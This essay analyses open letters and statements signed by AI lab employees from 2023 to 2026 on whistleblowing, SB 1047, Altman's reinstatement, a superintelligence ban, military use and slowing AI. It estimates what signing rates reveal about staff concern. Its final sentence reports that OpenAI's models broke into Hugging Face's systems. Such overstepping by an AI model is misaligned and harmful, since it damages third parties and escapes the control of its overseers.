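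*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that the agreements stopped hundreds of former employees from criticising the company, and says that many current employees did not know this was happening. Before May 2024, an outsider could easily have mistaken a former employee's legally required silence for contentment.

By the time the letter appeared in June, OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to former employees' shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. He therefore risked much less by signing the letter than by refusing to sign the exit papers in April. He thought that refusal would cost him most of what he owned, so it is the strongest evidence of his conviction.

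Former staff still had reasons to be nervous. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees depended on sales the company arranged. CNBC, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that in at least two of these sales former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares and current employees up to $10 million. One former employee asked OpenAI in late May whether it would ever exclude people from the sales, and had no answer by the time of CNBC's report.

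Current employees had not yet reached the exit paperwork, but they could lose their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said that OpenAI had fired him after he sent the board a memo criticising its security, and that the company told him he would otherwise have got only a warning. The official reason was that he had leaked information. (This is his side of the story, and OpenAI had not answered it publicly when Mowshowitz wrote about it more than a week later.)

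Confidentiality agreements also remained in force, which may be why the letter contains no examples of dangerous conduct. Platformer headlined its coverage *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo did give Roose an example. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in the tests.

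In reply to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also mentioned an anonymous staff hotline that OpenAI had opened in April. Her statement neither accepted nor rejected the four commitments. Google declined to comment.

### Were so few people worried?

OpenAI's signing rate counts only the four current employees who signed. The company had about 770 staff near the end of 2023, so the rate was around 0.5%, compared with about 5.8% for the extinction statement. At Google DeepMind, one current employee out of thousands signed.

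The roughly tenfold drop in the signing rate could mean that hardly anyone at OpenAI was concerned, though it's hard to believe that everyone who stayed had stopped worrying within a year. In favour of this reading, the organisers accepted anonymous signatures, so a worried employee could support the letter without giving her name to her manager. Some of the most worried people had also left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that August that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a human can) and now had about 16. But those departures can explain only part of the drop.

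The other reading is that many were concerned but few dared to sign. Kokotajlo told Roose that the current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Even anonymous signers had to trust the organisers and hope that the company would not identify them. But fear only explains why people who agreed with the letter might have hidden it, not how many of them there were.

Both readings assume that most employees had a chance to sign, which is doubtful. Nothing suggests that the organisers wanted a long list. Roose wrote that the group had rallied "in recent days", and AIWI notes that little is publicly known about how the group formed. A copy of the letter printed on 5 June 2024 has the same 13 signers as the website does now. The site lists contact email addresses but has no form for adding a name. Asking everyone at OpenAI to sign beforehand would also have risked alerting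 management.

The four anonymous employees were one in five of the current OpenAI employees approached if the organisers approached 20, but fewer than one in 190 if all 770 had the chance to sign. Comparing them with the safety staff may be more useful. If all four worked on AGI safety, which nobody outside the group can check, they made up between an eighth and a quarter of the people doing that work, depending on how many safety staff had left by June.

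A worried employee might also have left the letter unsigned because she disagreed with it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who counted himself among those who cared about the risks of AGI, called the letter a serious error in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that such people had always been free to voice their fears in public, with the support of lab leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. In his view, the commitment on confidential disclosures would let safety staff reveal whatever they saw fit, and product teams would respond by shutting them out of sensitive discussions.

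The letter's commitment on public disclosure is narrower than that. The signers accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted Achiam's prediction, because colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the launches. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, supported the other three commitments but thought the one on disclosure went too far.

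Achiam's account also helps explain the gap between the two signing rates. If he is right, OpenAI employees could safely say that AI might kill everyone, and at least 29 had signed a statement saying roughly that. Criticising the company was riskier, and even worried colleagues opposed publishing its secrets. The 13 signatures are therefore weak evidence that few employees were worried, but they don't show that many were either.

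### Anonymous signers and former employees

If the organisers had required names, the list might have included no current OpenAI employees, and readers might have concluded that nobody still working there agreed with the letter. The four anonymous signatures show that some did. But these signers risked less than they would have by giving their names, and readers can't tell whether they worked on safety or on making the models more powerful.

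Nanda was the only current employee of either company to give his name. This is weak evidence that Google DeepMind was more tolerant than OpenAI, because he is one person and had said he was not criticising his employer.

The anonymity of the two unnamed former OpenAI employees is more revealing. They withheld their names 12 days after the company had released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause, so they probably had other worries besides the clause. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, the main deterrents were confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. OpenAI's release of former staff from the clause removed none of these. A lab could still become less keen to collaborate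 with a critic, for example, or make life harder for the critic's friends who worked there.

Eight of the 13 signers had left the company they were listed under. According to a post that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. If so, at most about 1.4% of OpenAI's former employees signed the letter, compared with 0.5% of current staff, although the numbers of signers are very small. People who have left can speak more freely, but worried people are also more likely to leave, and either would produce a higher rate among former employees.

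Kokotajlo fits both explanations. He signed the extinction statement while working at OpenAI and signed a letter criticising AI companies only after leaving, but he had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Ziegler's case is different. He worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, said he had not been afraid to speak up internally, and later became concerned about the commercial race.

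Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both signed the extinction statement, left OpenAI weeks before the letter came out, but neither signed the letter. Leike had said publicly when he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sutskever's non-disparagement agreement was, according to Piper, mutual, so OpenAI's general release did not cover him.

Signing turned out to be less damaging than it might have been for some of the people who gave their names. AIWI reports that Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic and that Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind. In June 2024 they couldn't have known this, and none of them was then an OpenAI employee. Former OpenAI staff have continued to speak out. In April 2025, according to Fortune, 12 of them, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

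### Protection since 2024

The companies have changed some of their rules. In July 2024, after public discussion of similar clauses in Anthropic's severance agreements, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had begun removing them and would not enforce the existing ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In the current version, OpenAI (2026) bans retaliation against staff who raise AI safety concerns in good faith, and says they are always free to report to an outside authority. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

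AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, but warns that employees may not be able to enforce it in court. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

California has gone further. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that, shortly after the letter appeared, a state assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Similar protections became law through a later bill, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and bans contracts that stop "covered employees" from disclosing catastrophic risks. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that companies must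 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and that covered employees can sue over retaliation.

The law would still have done little for many potential signers of an open letter. It defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That leaves out most engineers and salespeople. The law protects reports to managers or the authorities, but the signers of the 2024 letter also wanted to be able to address the public. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a report unless someone has broken the law, and that the penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is only $10,000.

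US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would ban retaliation against whistleblowers nationwide, make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports and entitle successful claimants to double back pay. The Senate referred the bill to committee on 15 May 2025, and it had moved no further by June 2026, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

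OpenAI and Anthropic employees therefore have less reason to fear losing their vested shares for signing a critical letter in 2026 than they had in early 2024. But signing could still damage their careers, and some signers of the 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* again chose to stay anonymous. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The summary may provide another measure of concern, since it will include reports from people who would never sign an open letter.

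## The 2024 employee letter backing California's SB 1047

In the right-to-warn letter, employees asked for the freedom to speak about AI risks. Three months later, on 9 September 2024, a much larger group asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that several of their employers opposed.

State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harms" and take reasonable care to prevent them. These harms included the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many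 people or did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026.

The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opens with a quotation from the right-to-warn letter, so legislators working on these protections knew of the letter.

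Google, Meta and OpenAI campaigned against the bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Opponents predicted that it would hamper innovation because it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harm people do with them. OpenAI told Wiener that it supported the bill's intent but preferred federal law. According to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, OpenAI thought risks such as biological weapons were "best managed by the federal government and agencies". However, there was little federal law on AI at the time. Fortune (2024) noted that the existing framework was an executive order by President Biden, which his successor could easily undo.

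Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, replacing a planned regulator with a nine-member board. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain and some parts still concerned him. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, which left the decision to Newsom.

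### Who signed

The employees wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They thought companies could reasonably test for such dangers and guard against them, and called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers, and Axios reported around 120. The difference doesn't matter much and may only mean that a few people signed late. A bigger problem is that both totals include former as well as current employees. After Newsom vetoed the bill, its sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). If that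 figure refers to the same list, it counts former employees as current ones.

Some signers had already left their labs, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google more than a year before signing, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. Others still worked at a lab, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May and joined Anthropic, so he belongs in both groups.

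The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, found that 37 of the signers, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and three for Meta. The other 76 were people from Anthropic and xAI, former employees and anonymous signers. Some of the anonymous signers may also have worked for the bill's opponents, so 37 is a minimum.

These 37 people's signatures are better evidence of what lab employees believe than the others on the list. Keele was agreeing with Musk, and Anthropic's employees were roughly in line with Amodei, though they sounded surer than he had and were asking the state to regulate their own company along with its rivals. Former employees had no manager to please or annoy, but some had left after falling out with the company, so their signatures aren't reliable evidence of what those who stayed believe.

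An OpenAI employee who signed the letter was contradicting her company while it was lobbying the same governor. An employee who wasn't worried about AI risk had little reason to do that. If OpenAI was right about the bill's effects, the bill would also have reduced the value of her shares.

Still, signing probably took less courage than it would have in June. No current OpenAI employee had signed the right-to-warn letter by name, but 15 apparently signed the September letter by name, since Tech.co mentions the anonymous signers separately. They are unlikely to have become so much more worried over one summer. But the new letter had more than a hundred names on it, which offered some safety, and it accused nobody. An employee could say she was only disagreeing with her company about one bill, and its chief executive had himself asked Congress for regulation.

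The bill's whistleblower clause was also milder than the right-to-warn letter's last demand, because it protected only disclosures to government officials. Someone who shared Joshua Achiam's fear that colleagues would publish company secrets could therefore support the clause.

### The share of staff

The best available headcounts are from before and after September 2024: March 2023 and March 2025 for Google DeepMind, and late 2023 and 2026 for OpenAI. Since both companies were growing, the true signing rates should lie somewhere within these ranges:

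| Company | Current employees who signed | Headcount range | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 | 2,500 to 5,600 | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 770 to 4,500 | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| Meta | 3 | – | – |

If Google DeepMind grew steadily, it had about 4,800 employees in September 2024, and 0.4% of them signed. OpenAI had doubled in size during 2023. If it had doubled again by then, about 1% of its employees signed. On these assumptions, 34 of roughly 6,300 people at the two labs signed, or one in 185. Meta had only three signers and has tens of thousands of employees outside AI, so a signing rate for it would not be informative.

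Both rates are about a sixth of those for the extinction statement, which the chief executives had signed first. Some of the fall is to be expected when management changes sides. But the bill was also much more specific than the statement, and thousands of people had joined the two companies in the meantime.

A signing rate of 1% is also compatible with much wider agreement among employees. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill, and the bill's sponsors put support among Californian voters at 77%. Neither claim is about lab employees, and both come from people who wanted the bill to pass. But if half of OpenAI's employees agreed with the bill, only one in 50 of those who agreed would have signed, which is not implausible for a letter that many of them may never have seen.

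### Two former employees answer OpenAI

Kokotajlo and Saunders had already written to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 22 August, after OpenAI came out against the bill. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) says they joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying.

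They answered each of OpenAI's main objections. They said the federal proposals OpenAI preferred would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that Congress had shown no willingness to pass anything stronger. They dismissed the warning that developers would leave California, since the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. They added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had stayed.

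Their best argument was that complying would take little extra work, since AI companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would do most of what the bill required. Saunders and Kokotajlo said the main difference was that the companies would now have to show the public that they were keeping those promises. If that is right, OpenAI was resisting outside enforcement more than the safety work. A company might reasonably object to being sued over a voluntary promise, particularly if the law described the promise vaguely.

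OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with this account of its position, according to *Disappointed but not surprised*, a TechCrunch story. It pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed and repeated that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI. So OpenAI presented the dispute as being about which government should act, and did not claim that the dangers were imaginary.

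The letter adds little to what was already known about its writers' beliefs, since both had signed the right-to-warn letter. It is more useful for explaining why a worried person might want this bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the only reason OpenAI's lapses had not caused a catastrophe was that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They expected someone to build one and didn't trust the companies to be ready.

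But those are two separate beliefs, one about the technology and one about the companies. A colleague who shared only the belief about the companies could also have backed the bill.

### Backing the bill without fearing catastrophe

The employees who signed in September did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, describes the bill as a way of reducing the risk of "existential catastrophes". Many supporters no doubt saw it that way, but an engineer who thought talk of rogue AI was science fiction could still have signed sincerely, out of worry that a chatbot might help a terrorist grow a virus.

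She could also have signed while doubting even that. Testing a product is sensible when nobody knows how dangerous it is, and a sceptic might welcome tests because he expects them to find nothing. Someone else might have cared mainly about the whistleblower clause, perhaps after learning about OpenAI's exit agreements that May. These people would have had to accept a sentence about severe risks that they doubted, but signers of the 2023 pause letter had signed despite larger disagreements with its text.

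Opinion polls on the bill show that support for a policy can depend on more than beliefs about the risk. In late August, a think tank that favours regulation asked Californians about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions, and about 70% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about a new state agency that could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and only 28% were in favour. The gap probably reflects the different descriptions of the bill rather than Californians' fear of AI. Lab employees presumably knew more about the bill than the average voter, so wording would have swayed them less, but they were also judging the law as well as the danger.

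An employee could also be very worried about AI and still oppose the bill. Suppose one employee thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster costing $500 billion, and expects the law to cut that chance by a tenth. To her, the law is worth $500 million (0.01 × 0.1 × $500 billion). Her colleague puts the chance at 20%, but thinks the bill is so badly drafted that it would cut the risk by only a thousandth. To him, it is worth $100 million. If complying would cost the industry $200 million, she should support the bill and he should oppose it, even though he thinks a disaster is 20 times as likely as she does.

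Something like this may have happened among the companies' leaders. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, yet OpenAI and Google opposed the bill and Anthropic was lukewarm. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's complaints were not made in good faith. They may be right, but a company that would have to pay for compliance has reasons to oppose a law whatever its chief executive believes about extinction. Its employees have the same reasons, though weaker ones, because they own shares. This is another reason to treat the 37 employees' signatures as better evidence of belief than their employers' lobbying.

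It is fair to infer that these 37 people were worried about serious misuse of AI and unwilling to leave the matter to their employers. Their signatures don't show that they feared AI would kill everyone, although some surely did.

### Signatures for a veto

A few lab employees publicly took the other side. In September 2024, opponents of the bill petitioned Newsom to veto it. They argued in the petition, *Open Letter*, that the bill would stifle open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and drive away investment. The petition lists 228 signatures, mostly from startup founders, investors and academics. Anyone could sign through a web form, and at least four people appear twice.

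Only five signers listed a big AI developer as their employer. Three were from Meta, one was a software engineer at Google, and the fifth was Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yann LeCun also signed, but as a professor at New York University, without mentioning that he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

Fifteen OpenAI employees publicly supported the bill and one publicly asked for a veto, even though asking for a veto meant agreeing with the company. These counts do not show that OpenAI's staff favoured the bill by 15 to one, because the employee letter was aimed at people who had worked at AI labs, whereas the petition circulated mainly among startups and universities. OpenAI's lobbyists were also already making the opponents' case, so an employee who disliked the bill had little reason to repeat it. The comparison suggests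 that the supporters cared more, or at least felt a greater need to be heard.

The comments that some petitioners left for Newsom show that a signature against the bill is weak evidence of the signer's view of the risk. Brian Holtz, a software engineer at Walmart, predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028". Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought "AI risks are worth worry" but wanted them to be better understood before any regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected on safety grounds. He expected companies to avoid liability by copying each other's precautions, which would discourage them from inventing better ones. None of the three worked at a frontier lab, but Kaiser or a colleague who stayed silent could have held any of these views.

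### The veto and its successors

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. But he accepted much of what the employees had said about the danger, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

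After the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with three people from the AI companies, Cullen O'Keefe, Jeffrey Wu and Saunders, all of whom had left OpenAI. The sponsors may have picked the best speakers, but current employees probably found it easier to sign a letter than to give an interview criticising the governor's decision and, by implication, their employer's lobbying.

Newsom also convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and gives companies and the public a way to report dangerous incidents (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by Wiener's office, includes endorsements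 from professors, startup founders and campaigners, none identified as a current employee of a frontier lab. But Wiener's office chose which endorsements to include, so this is weak evidence that lab employees had lost interest.

Lab employees' signatures in support of SB 53 would have been weaker evidence of their beliefs than signatures in support of SB 1047. According to Wiener's office, SB 53 wrote into law promises the companies had already made, so supporting it put an employee less at odds with management. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar because she agreed to sign it only if legislators brought it closer to California's law.

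## Letters with a stronger demand or a different subject

At most about 2% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting SB 1047. Ten months earlier, 97% had signed a letter unrelated to AI legislation.

### The letter to reinstate Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, employees told the board in a letter that they might leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signers among roughly 770 staff. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

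If all 747 were sincere, then reach, agreement and willingness must each have been at least 97%, since their product is 97% and none of them can exceed 100%. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff heard about this letter and signed it within a day, so a general dislike of signing open letters can't explain why so few signed the others.

It is less clear what the signers agreed with. They told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", but an employee with no opinion on that had other reasons to sign, including money. OpenAI was preparing a sale that would let staff sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman and most of the researchers. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also still trying to bring Altman back.

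Fear that the company would collapse gave even employees who agreed with the board a reason to sign. By Monday afternoon, an employee who thought the directors had been right to fire Altman knew that most of her colleagues were threatening to leave. If they left, little of the company would remain whether or not she had signed, and Altman's return looked like the surest way to keep them. She could therefore sincerely want him back while still thinking he deserved to be fired.

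A threat to resign is normally strong evidence of what signers believe because it puts their jobs at risk, but Microsoft had made this threat much less risky. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the signers saying that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" at a new subsidiary. The signers also wrote only that they might leave. Altman returned on 22 November, so nobody had to carry out the threat.

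Not signing, however, became riskier as the list grew, because a missing name stands out more when 97% of the staff have signed than when two-thirds have, and Altman might soon be back in charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later fired, did not sign and said there had been pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the signers had not asked for an independent board to replace it. So even for this letter, a missing signature did not necessarily mean support for the directors.

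Ilya Sutskever's signature is the hardest to read as a statement of belief. As a board member, he voted to dismiss Altman on a Friday, and the following Monday he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He may have changed his mind about the decision or only wanted to save the company from its consequences.

Equity, peer pressure and fear of collapse all encouraged employees to sign, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed. Management's approval alone doesn't bring the share of staff who sign anywhere near 97%. Altman had signed the extinction statement six months earlier, and only about 6% of his staff joined him. Employees had no deadline then, and nothing of their own to lose by not signing.

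### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies openly aim to build it within a decade, so employees of those companies who signed would be asking for a ban on their employer's main goal.

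Very few AI company employees signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signers at the launch. A few weeks later, *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, counted 15 signers at the three labs whose chief executives had signed the extinction statement. The table compares these counts with the names visible on the extinction statement the day after its launch.

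| Employer | Extinction statement, 31 May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 15 |

The labs had grown much larger in between, so the signing rates fell much further than the counts. Using the nearest available headcounts, about 0.1% of staff signed at each of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared with about 3% and 1.3% respectively on the earlier list. Anthropic was smaller than either and had the most signers, so its rate was again the highest. The institute found no signers at Meta or xAI, and none among the corporate leaders of the American labs. The only chief executive it found was Zhang Peng of Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

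The share of employees who agreed with the statement could be much higher than the 0.1% who signed it. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. But the statement had only 71,390 signatures in July 2026, fewer than one for every 3,000 American adults even if all the signers were American adults. The institute has elsewhere given a total of more than 120,000, which would hardly change the comparison. Lab employees were presumably much more likely than the public to have heard of the statement, but it was also open to the public, and no lab is known to have circulated it.

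Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was one of the few who signed. He said it seemed "really bad" to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone, and he wished the companies could coordinate not to. Daniel Kokotajlo, by then a former employee, called the statement "basically common sense" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Kokotajlo also recalled hearing at OpenAI that the company had to "sell the public" on human-level AI or people would not let it be built.

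Three things could have kept the number of signers down: the demand, the organiser and the employers' hostility.

OpenAI, at least, was hostile to some of its critics. Twelve days before the superintelligence statement launched, Fortune (2025) reported that a three-person non-profit that had worked on California's AI safety law was accusing the company of intimidation. OpenAI had served subpoenas on some of its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, described "a knock at my door in Oklahoma" and a demand for every document he had about OpenAI's governance and investors. An OpenAI employee who read this might well have decided not to sign a call for a ban. But Google DeepMind's staff signed at about the same tiny rate. And the year before, 34 named employees of the two labs had backed SB 1047 while their companies lobbied against it, compared with nine who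 signed the superintelligence statement.

It is harder to rule out that the organiser deterred lab employees from signing. The institute persistently criticised the labs, and it grades AI companies on safety. In its announcement of the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its director Anthony Aguirre describes the companies' race towards smarter-than-human AI as "wildly out of step with what the public wants". The other signers included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and the political strategist Steve Bannon, who helped the institute show that its coalition was broad but may not have attracted machine-learning engineers. The pause letter came from the same organiser and also had few lab signers, but it made a strong demand too, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the organiser from that of the demand.

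The demand probably mattered most, but people disagreed about how strong it was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz, who also signed, thought it would hardly affect AI development for the next few years if superintelligence is as far away as many of its critics believe. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, replied that any workable version would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power, and he didn't see how existing research could continue until someone had proved it safe.

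If Mowshowitz is right about timing, people who expect to build superintelligence soon would see the ban as a greater sacrifice than people who think it is distant. Those who expect to build it soon are concentrated at the labs. Some of them are also among the most frightened of the result, but to sign, they would have had to call for an end to the work they had chosen.

Some employees who are afraid of AI have explained why they don't campaign for a ban. They think that governments would never adopt one or would handle it badly, or that calling for one too early would waste political support they may need later, when there is better evidence of danger. Some also fear losing influence inside the company if they campaign publicly. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course,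 but that 2025 was too early to push for it.

Gao later also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did more than 1,100 others. Most of them evidently found its milder request easier to support.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let the military use its models without restrictions. Anthropic refused to let it use them for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

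The list grew so quickly that news reports from the same day give different counts. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, while *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (Silberling, 2026) counted more than 300 and more than 60. The next day there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand.

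The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that each signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI, but let signers withhold their names from the public. Engadget reported that about half had done so when the list had just over 450 signatures. Some of them would presumably have signed publicly if that had been the only option, so requiring names would have shortened the list by at most about half.

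OpenAI's 93 signers were about 2% of its 4,500 employees. Google's rate is much harder to work out because the letter was open to the whole company, which employs well over 100,000 people, and the published count doesn't separate Google DeepMind employees from the rest. If all 573 Google signers worked at DeepMind, they would be about 10% of its March 2025 headcount. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees also sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

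A few people went further than signing. Employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the dispute. Giving up a senior job is much stronger evidence of conviction than adding a name, anonymous or not, to a list of hundreds.

At Google, the protest continued after the company made its own deal with the Pentagon. In May, a Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that about a thousand people had signed a letter to management against military use. Another person told the magazine that Google had made organising harder since the 2018 protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If so, letters probably reach fewer Google employees than they did in 2018,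 and a short list of signatures from Google is weaker evidence that few employees agree.

Ninety-three OpenAI employees signed the military letter, while four had signed the superintelligence statement four months earlier. Anonymity doesn't explain the gap, since if half of the 93 gave their names, that is still more than ten times as many as signed the statement. The gap may mean that OpenAI's employees care more about what AI is used for now than about what it might do later.

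But the two letters differed in more than their subject. The military letter was to these employees' own bosses, during a crisis with a deadline, so they were much more likely to hear about it. Its signers asked the companies to keep refusing some uses of their models, which might lose them a contract, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop them from pursuing their central aim. Signers could also direct their anger at the Pentagon instead of their employer. Any of these differences could have raised the number of signatures on the military letter even if OpenAI's staff were as worried about extinction as about surveillance.

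The extinction statement also counts against the simple explanation. It concerned a future catastrophe and offered no anonymity, yet about 6% of OpenAI employees signed it, nearly three times the rate for the military letter. Part of the difference is probably because OpenAI was then much smaller and had a larger share of researchers. Still, some employees were willing to sign a warning about the distant future when their chief executive had also signed it and signing didn't require them to give anything up.

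## The July 2026 statement Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help the world prepare to slow down AI development in case that becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

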